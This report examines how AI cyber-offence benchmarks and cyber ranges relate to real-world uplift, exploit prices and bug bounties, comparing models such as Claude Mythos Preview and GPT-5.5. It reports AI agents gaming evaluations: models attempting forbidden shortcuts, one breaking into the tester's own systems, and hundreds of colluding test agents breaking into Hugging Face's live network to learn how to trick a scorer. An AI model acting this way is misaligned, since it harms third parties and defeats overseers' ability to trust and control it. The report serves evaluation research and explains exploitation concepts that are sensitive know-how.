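# Testing AI cyber-offence evaluations against exploit prices, bug bounties and exploitation records

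## Test scores, exploit prices and the question of real uplift

Cyber-offence evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run them on new models. The result is usually a score, such as the share of hacking puzzles a model solved or the number of steps it completed on a simulated company network. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that decisions about releasing the most advanced systems increasingly rely on these scores. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

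It is much harder to say what a score means outside the test. A model that solves nine puzzles in ten might make serious attacks common, make existing attacks somewhat cheaper, or change very little. Some evidence comes from outside AI testing. Governments buy ways into phones at prices that sometimes become public, software makers pay outsiders to report flaws, and investigators record how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure. Comparing test scores with these prices and records is one way to judge how much a model would add to real attacks.

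### From flaw to attack

Suppose the code that displays pictures in a phone's messaging app contains a mistake that nobody has noticed for six years. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make software do what its owner forbids. When a researcher finds it, she knows at first only that a certain kind of picture makes the app misbehave, and many flaws never lead to more than a crash. To take advantage of the flaw, she needs an exploit, which is working code or input that uses it. Suppose she builds one that lets her run her own code on a phone by sending it a picture from anywhere in the world. This is called remote code execution (RCE). She still does not control the phone, because its operating system isolates each app from the rest, and she needs further exploits to get past that isolation. Several exploits that together take an attacker from no access to full control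 of a device are called a full chain.

The app's maker does not know about the flaw, so the researcher holds a zero-day (the word covers both the flaw and an exploit for it). She can report it to the maker, which may fix it and pay her a bug bounty. Or she can sell it to an exploit broker, a firm that buys unreported exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. The broker's advertised offer price may differ from the sale price, which is known only from documented deals. The flaw may not stay secret after a sale, because someone else can find it independently, which the trade calls a bug collision.

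Suppose that happens a year after the sale, and the second finder reports the flaw. The maker issues a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is now an n-day, and still works on any phone without the patch. A zero-day becomes an n-day when the vendor issues a fix, according to the glossary in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The announcement reaches owners and attackers at the same time. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attackers now start scanning for vulnerable machines within minutes of a CVE's publication. Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. In this example it is negative, because the broker's customer had already been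 using the flaw for months.

An exploit is usually only part of an attack. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, summarises the stages given in the International AI Safety Report 2026: reconnaissance, identifying vulnerabilities, developing the attack, executing it, keeping access, and carrying out the attacker's aim. Many intruders need no exploit because they log in with stolen passwords. According to a figure cited by CSIS, 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware.

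### What a test can measure

Tests stop at different points on this path, and their scores are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (using a weakness somebody has already found). An attacker starting from nothing needs both, but most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks the research group compiled measure exploit development, often by giving the model a description of the flaw. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Discovery is also hard to grade in real software, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

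Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles usually combine the two skills on a small scale. The player retrieves a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed system. Cybench, a widely used set, takes 40 such puzzles from professional competitions. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how AI agents had reached their flags and separated genuine exploitation from shortcuts. For the median of six models, 62% of the flags captured on Cybench were genuine, compared with 86% on another set, CTFTiny. A model's training data may also have included the answers, because public tests use flaws whose exploits and fixes are already online. Heldt and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using five nonpublic software environments, some containing flaws that were still unpatched when they ran the tests.

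The nearest common test of a complete attack on a defended network is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack step by step. One range that UK AISI uses has 32 steps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that success on individual steps does not reliably predict success on the full sequence. UK AISI has also found a wider gap between models on its ranges than on its narrow tasks. It treats this finding as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a stalled agent lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. Most ranges also have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, so they omit much of what makes a real network difficult to attack.

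### Uplift depends on who is attacking

Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. A test that runs a model on its own does not measure uplift, because it has no unaided attacker for comparison. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift into parts. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for total attempts, meaning the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. If a model doubled a group's success rate and tripled its attempts, successful attacks would rise sixfold. Target uplift is the ability to reach larger or better-defended victims, and the paper gives no simple formula for it.

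How much a model that can write the messaging-app exploit helps depends on who uses it. A novice gains something that was out of his reach, though he may not know how to make money from access to a phone. A criminal group may already have the servers, the victims and a way to collect a ransom, and lack only the exploit. An intelligence service employs people who could have written the exploit anyway, so the model saves them some weeks.

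Forecasts disagree about who gains most from AI. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* expected a moderate uplift in malware and exploits for novices, from a low base, and a minimal one for organised crime. It saw a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the most capable states. CSIS, drawing on the security company CrowdStrike, argues that mid-level groups benefit most, because they know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the manpower to work at scale.

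Experiments have not settled how much real uplift AI gives attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for UK AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. However, the uplift estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite pattern in a competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Elite teams using AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as human-only elite teams, while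 less skilled teams did worse. These are a vendor's figures from a contest and deserve less weight than a randomised trial, but the contestants used agents, which act on their own, whereas the trial's participants had chatbots.

That difference mattered a great deal. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The trial's small uplift therefore applied to one generation of tools and was out of date within months. Once an agent can do the technical part alone, its user's technical skill matters less and uplift depends more on everything else an attack requires, so the result doesn't show that every novice is now a capable criminal. A study of posts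 on underground forums, described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, found that most cybercriminals were struggling to adopt AI because they lacked skills and resources.

### Why a percentage needs calibration

A model that scores 80% on Cybench has solved 32 of its 40 puzzles. The score does not show whether a rise from 40% to 80% would double the harm an attacker could do, multiply it by ten or leave it unchanged. Similarly, a thermometer with unlabelled marks can show that one day is hotter than another, but nobody can read a temperature from it until someone has checked it against freezing and boiling water. Calibrating a hacking test means checking its scores against an outside measure so that they can be read as amounts of real effect.

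Phishing shows that a proven AI capability may not lead to more attacks. By 2024, several experiments had shown that language models write persuasive fraudulent emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a resulting rise in attacks. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group saw attacks fall sharply that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. If that explanation is right, scammers were limited by their supply of web addresses rather than their ability to write emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a risk assessment must cover what could go wrong, how often it will, and how bad the consequences would be, and that a capability test covers only the first and part of the second. *Beyond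 Autonomous Attacks*, with later data, cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails, so the 2023 result may not have lasted.

Testers already convert some results into time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, and that newer models had doubled it in 4.7 months. Hours of work are easier to interpret than a percentage, but they don't measure what anyone would pay for that work or how many more break-ins it would cause.

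### Prices, bounties and time to exploit

Exploit prices come from brokers' published offers and from occasional sales revealed in court cases or leaks. A price might reflect difficulty, since an exploit that takes a skilled team months to build should cost more than one that takes a weekend. It also reflects demand. Governments want access to particular people's phones, so a full exploit chain for a popular phone can sell for far more than an equally difficult exploit for hospital software, even if the hospital exploit could do more damage. If models made exploits easy to produce, prices ought to fall, unless demand grew or defences improved at the same time.

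Bug bounties are payments from software makers, who set the amounts and often publish them. Makers usually pay more for flaws they consider more dangerous, so a bounty is loosely tied to potential harm. The amount also depends on the maker's budget and its wish to attract researchers to one product over another. When Murray and colleagues needed to rank the tasks in BountyBench, a test built from real bounty cases, they found that the payment did not always match how hard the task was.

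Data on time to exploit come from security companies that investigate break-ins and from public agencies that track which flaws are under attack. It is the only one of these measures that records what attackers did, and a shorter interval means more machines are still unpatched when attacks begin. If models speed up exploit writing, the interval should shrink. But it was already shrinking before capable models existed, and a recorded first use is only the first that somebody noticed. The measure also counts a flaw used against one diplomat the same as one used against ten thousand companies.

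### No accepted conversion to money or attacks

Several groups have tried to convert test scores into dollars or attack rates, but no published method has won general acceptance. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed security experts the hardest Cybench puzzle a hypothetical model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with that model's help. Given a baseline of 25% without AI, the experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the day and 40–65% with a model that had saturated Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers set aside two people's answers because of a misunderstanding, and the remaining opinions diverged widely. Epoch AI has since judged that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench, so this mapping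 cannot distinguish it from anything stronger.

The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of attack. It estimates the expected annual loss from each in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts estimated the AI-assisted figures for one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and language models simulating experts did so for the other eight. Where both groups estimated the same scenario, the humans expected far larger increases in risk than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connects benchmark scores to uplift, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

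Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, similarly multiply attack volume, success probability and harm, using cyber range results as the evidence of ability. They describe their parameter values as their own illustrative assumptions. They adopt an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, a model that raised the total by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. This range does not include uncertainty about the model's score.

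Some developers have written real-world quantities into their safety policies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, which the company Magic chose as its danger threshold, and a doubling of operators' productivity, which OpenAI proposed in 2023 and later dropped. A company using either threshold would still have to work out which test result corresponds to it. As of September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

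Controlled trials comparing attackers with and without AI would supply better data, and Murray and colleagues would prefer them to expert guesses. But such trials are expensive, and they are practically impossible for the most capable attackers because researchers cannot recruit intelligence services as participants.

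## Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks

Apart from the flaws it found in working software, the public evidence about Claude Mythos Preview comes mainly from tests of the model on its own. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the general public. The two models scored about the same on several established tests and no cyber catastrophe followed, so some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. But Mythos Preview was ahead on two benchmarks published in May, and far ahead on one of them. Both sets of results can be right because the tests define success differently.

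### What counts as a success

CTF tests are the simplest to mark, because a model either submits the right hidden string or does not. Cybench has 40 puzzles, chosen to span a wide range of difficulty. UK AISI sorts its own suite into four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

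CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 real open-source projects. The model receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the program, which is only the first step in building an exploit. According to Epoch AI, the crash counts only if the same input does not crash the patched version. This rule is meant to exclude crashes with other causes.

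Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far past the crash a model can get. They collected 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and left V8's usual protections switched on. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, along with the source code and debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each consisting of a round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities at five levels:

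- The model's input reaches the code that the patch changed.
- It triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the fixed one does not.
- It gains some control over memory, but only inside the sandbox that V8 puts around its own data.
- It reaches memory outside that sandbox.
- It takes over the program and runs code of the attacker's choosing.

Software checks each capability. The checks for the upper three levels use secret values that change each round, so a model cannot pass just by reporting success.

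Grading by levels shows how far each model got. Taking the best of three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37. A test that scored only crashes would have shown only a modest gap between them. But Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on two and never ran its own code. None of the other seven models, all publicly available, got outside the sandbox in this main run.

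Even the top level falls short of a full exploit chain because, as Epoch AI notes, the code runs inside the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would also have to escape. Lee and Brumley did not grade the work of making an exploit usable in an attack, such as evading security software or handling targets whose exact software version is unknown. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks.

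*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, uses a much larger set of 898 flaws and marks each attempt pass or fail. Of these flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. It must turn this into an exploit that retrieves a secret string, which it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. A separate AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In the main run, with standard defences off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4, the next best model, on 54. Some of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

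UK AISI's two cyber ranges each cover a whole attack on a small network, starting after the attacker has gained access. The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates the network of an industrial site. UK AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how often it finishes the attack.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked like an equal

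On UK AISI's expert CTF tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so that model's published score changed by more than the gap between the two models. They were also close on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. A chart in The Decoder shows both averaging around 22 steps.

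Saturation explains part of this. Epoch AI found that scores on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were close to the maximum. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow suite every time. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once testers lifted a limit on the amount of text it could process. The highest achievable score on a test can also be below 100%, because some tasks have faulty instructions. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

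The other part of the explanation is that two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation. Some early comparisons used a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

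| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI expert CTF tasks | 68.6% (early version) | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, attack finished | 3 of 10 (early), 6 of 10 (April) | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, attack finished | none (early), 3 of 10 (April) | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitBench, flaw triggered | 37 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
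| ExploitBench, own code run | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, which mainly scores models on how much simulated money they steal.

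Epoch AI gathered many of the index's scores from companies' own documents and charts, and the companies use different rules. Most of the benchmark scores are success rates for a single attempt, but OpenAI's CTF figures count a task as solved if any of 12 attempts works. The two intervals also overlap, so the index alone leaves the size of the gap uncertain, though the ExploitBench results make it hard to argue that there was no gap.

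The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models fit long-term trends and do not mark a sudden jump. It cites a roughly accurate forecast of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. Progress in ordinary programming may well have been steady, but that is weak evidence about progress in turning a crash into a working exploit, where Mythos Preview stood out. UK AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trend for cyber tasks, but it could not tell whether this was a one-off or the start of faster progress.

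Later models have raised the scores by smaller amounts. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Mythos 5 stood at 83.8% on CyberGym and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%, a gap too small to rank them on a test this near its maximum score. UK AISI found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was mostly six to ten months.

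### Flaws that somebody had already found

The flaws in CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are all publicly known, so a model might have seen a solution in its training data. Lee and Brumley designed their checks so that copying an old exploit would not be enough. They found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit, because the addresses change between rounds. They saw models drawing on general technique, much as a human researcher would, but do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Wang and colleagues say that complete exploits for their flaws are not widely available. In one case they describe, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended.

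Starting from a known flaw is the right way to test n-day attacks, because an attacker who reads a new patch has much the same information as a model in ExploitBench. The results are weaker evidence about zero-day attacks.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, withdraws his earlier claim that Mythos Preview could break into almost any computer on Earth, partly because nobody had shown that the model could combine enough flaws to get into a hardened device. But he argues that the benchmarks on which the model looked ordinary were not designed to measure the ability that had worried people, finding serious unknown flaws in important software.

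ExploitGym offers some accidental evidence on this point. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secret strings, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the one supplied. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of its 210 cases. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched the code for another. The models may have recalled some of these flaws from known bugs in old software, so they are weaker evidence than a new flaw in a current product. The scoring method also affects how the models compare. They were almost level on secret strings retrieved, and Mythos Preview leads clearly, by 157 to 120, only when the judge rejects unintended routes.

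An unpublished Anthropic benchmark, in which a model must find a flaw in open-source code and then exploit it, may come closest to testing discovery. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview achieved at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. A crash is the lowest grade of success on this test too.

### Defences switched off

ExploitGym's headline results come from software without its standard protections, such as random placement of code in memory, which hides its location from attackers. Wang and colleagues reran every solved task with the protections on, and most of the exploits failed. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and no other model had more than three left.

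This is a serious objection to reading 157 as a count of usable attacks, but it is not evidence that the two models were equal. With the defences on, Mythos Preview had about twice as many exploits as GPT-5.5, up from about 1.3 times as many without them. The change was greatest in V8, where 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits still worked, compared with 3 of GPT-5.5's 27. On ExploitBench, which uses different flaws and marking, V8's sandbox also stopped GPT-5.5 much more often than Mythos Preview. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better, with eight exploits still working to Mythos Preview's three.

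The two-hour limit, by contrast, lowered Mythos Preview's score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, it reached 204 exploits with defences off and was still producing more. The older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

### Impossible tasks and forbidden shortcuts

Wang and colleagues did not restrict ExploitGym to flaws that can lead to code execution, because checking each one would be extremely difficult. They told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks, which would be 27% of the tasks that can be solved if the true share is 65%. This correction raises every model's score by the same proportion, so it does not change the ranking. Epoch AI also found that the exact figure hardly affected its index.

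A model given an impossible task may also try to get around the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that UK AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. Every model the institute checked sometimes tried a prohibited shortcut, such as searching the internet for the answer. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor may have missed some shortcuts.

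Shortcuts inflate scores only if they succeed and go undetected. UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand and know of no published result affected by a shortcut they missed. ExploitGym uses AI judges. In a check of 58 successful attempts, the verdicts of OpenAI's judge all matched those of human experts, while Anthropic's judge wrongly accepted two exploits for unrelated bugs. Only Anthropic's judge reviewed Mythos Preview's runs, so its score of 157 may be slightly too high, but an error rate of two in 58 could not explain the whole gap with GPT-5.5.

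### How much is the model and how much the harness

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and keeps track of its work. A better harness can raise a score without any change in the model. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* describes a system that scored 97% on the benchmark in August 2026, about 13 points above Mythos 5, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model. About 30% of its successful crashes came from conventional tools, without any calls to an AI model. These tools included fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash.

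TrendAI's score does not support the claim by the company, which sells security products, that a better system adds 50 percentage points while a better model adds a few. Opus 4.6 scores 74% on CyberGym alone, so the rest of TrendAI's system, which included six other models, added 23 points. The system also drew on more than 15,500 inputs from earlier successes and went through 60 rounds of development, so its score is hard to compare with that of a model making one attempt at each task.

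The result still weakens CyberGym as a measure of what a new model adds. If a fuzzer can produce nearly a third of the crashes, attackers could have found many of them without AI. This is less of a concern for ExploitBench, since fuzzers can trigger flaws but do not build exploits. Lee and Brumley ran every model in the same simple harness, then repeated the tests with variations. With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, up from none, and the average cost per attempt fell from $51 to $10. Mythos Preview had succeeded on 18 flaws in the simple harness. Hints during the task helped GPT-5.5 at the middle level but made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro perform much worse, so no single harness is fair to every model.

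The harness may matter more in attacks on networks. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine and no supporting software. In part of the test, the models tried to break into a defended company network and were scored from the network's own logs. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The article reports that the ranking disappeared once the models had inexpensive supporting software. Testing a weaker model without such software can therefore understate what it would do for an attacker willing to build tools around it.

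### No defenders, and the Hugging Face break-in

UK AISI's ranges, like most, have no defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. A score on The Last Ones might overstate the danger to any organisation that monitors its network.

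In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had unsolvable ExploitGym tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. They believed a judge would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

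The break-in is evidence that range results should not be dismissed just because the ranges lack defenders. Hugging Face had monitoring, but the agents still entered its production network, took credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The defenders did make a difference, however. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff removed the attackers and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

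A single incident gives no success rate, and Mythos Preview did not carry out this attack. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release. Hundreds of agents also worked together, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Benchmarks and ranges normally test one agent at a time, so they may understate what an attacker could do with hundreds, even though their lack of defenders makes each agent's task too easy.

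UK AISI disclosed that, in a later exercise of its own, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one over 122 runs with seven models, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. The institute had already said in the spring that it was building ranges with active defences, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

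### What the tests say about human attackers

None of these benchmarks measures uplift. The randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues used chatbots from 2025, so it cannot show what anyone would gain from Mythos Preview.

The model might help experts as well as novices. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee and the original exploit's author had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Wiblin also cites Anthropic's own tests on a version of the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. If results like these hold more widely, the model would save time for people who can already write exploits and might let them attempt exploits they would otherwise have abandoned.

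An attacker's gains also depend on which version of a model he can use. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the developers' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it had taken any action. But the researchers used ordinary prompts and did not try to get around the filters, as a determined attacker would. The filters also don't apply to a downloadable model that an attacker runs on his own machines.

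### Hours of expert work

The main alternative to scoring a model with a percentage or a sum of money is to measure the length of task it can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Lyptus Research has applied this measure, called a time horizon, to cybersecurity. The tests it has run include InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, and NL2Bash, in which a model turns plain English instructions into computer commands.

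UK AISI publishes a similar measure based on its own tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months as new models came out, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

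Time-horizon estimates, like the older benchmarks, are now limited by a lack of hard tasks. The longest task in UK AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the data don't show at what task length it would begin to fail. UK AISI can estimate a time horizon only by tightly limiting how much text a model may process on each task. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate one. Human completion times can also be a misleading measure of difficulty, since models fail at some tasks that take people little time but easily complete others that people find hard.

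Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 each on average. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws come to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which it ran its own code. Lee and Brumley note that Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 for a working exploit of any of these flaws. Google pays only the first person to submit an exploit, and the exploit must work against the version of V8 in use at the time, so exploits for the 18 flaws would not necessarily have earned $180,000.

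## BountyBench and SCONE-bench: scoring agents in dollars

Two public benchmarks use dollar amounts to score AI agents. BountyBench, from Stanford University, adds up the bug bounties that were paid for the flaws an agent finds or fixes. SCONE-bench, from researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme and a partner programme called MATS, counts the money an agent takes from financial software in a simulation. The two totals measure different things, and both depend heavily on which targets the researchers included, even though a familiar unit like dollars makes them look easier to interpret than percentages.

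### Three tasks built on paid bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses working copies of 25 open-source systems containing a total of 40 flaws that had earned bounties. Each flaw is the basis of three tasks.

In Detect, the agent receives the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needs, but no hint about the flaw. It must write an exploit, which usually passes if it works on the current version of the system and fails on a version in which the researchers have fixed one of the known flaws. In Exploit, the agent also receives the original bug report and must produce a specific effect, which a script checks for. In Patch, it must change the code so that the researchers' own exploit stops working while the system still passes its tests.

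Bounty programmes pay for two of these kinds of work. BountyBench values each Detect task at the award for reporting the flaw, from $40 to $30,485, and each Patch task at the award for fixing it, from $10 to $7,621. An agent has up to three attempts at each task and earns the full award if one of them works. Zhang and colleagues then subtract the token cost, the price of the text the model processed, including in failed attempts.

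### One agent's accounts

The best Detect result came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running the o3 model. It solved 5 of the 40 tasks (12.5%), worth $3,720 in awards. Running it on all 40 tasks cost about $123, leaving about $3,597. On Patch, it solved 36 tasks (90%), worth $14,152, at a cost of about $45, leaving about $14,107. With the cheaper o4-mini model, Codex CLI also solved 36 Patch tasks, but not exactly the same ones, and its awards came to $14,422.

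The costs for Codex CLI are estimates, because the researchers had only its total bills and had to divide them among the tasks, but doubling the $123 would barely change the result. Leaving out human labour matters more. Someone who reports a flaw may spend weeks or months answering the project's questions, and a project may reject a patch that passes the benchmark's tests.

The eight agents earned a total of $9,700 for Detect and $69,508 for Patch. These totals count a bounty once for each agent that earned it. If each bounty counts only once, the totals fall to $5,825 and about $14,800.

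A hint about the general category of weakness raised the Detect total for all eight agents to $18,705, and the total for Codex CLI with o3 to $6,630. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its computing budget to try the categories one by one, since there are fewer than 1,000. But each pass through the 40 tasks cost Codex CLI with o3 about $98, so trying 100 categories would cost about $9,800, more than it would earn. Trying only the 27 categories that occur in the benchmark would cost about $2,600, but a real bounty hunter would not know which ones to choose.

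All these scores come from models available in the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues announced the benchmark that May with results for five agents, and the final version has eight, so summaries of it differ. Nobody appears to have published BountyBench results for a 2026 model, and the 12.5% score on Detect is a poor guide to how current models would do.

### No dollar value for Exploit

The highest Exploit score was 67.5%, by an agent that the researchers built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent earned no money for this because, in a bounty programme, the organisation reproduces a reported flaw as part of its own checking and gives no separate award for it. Zhang and colleagues add that the harm from an attack is harder to quantify than a bounty.

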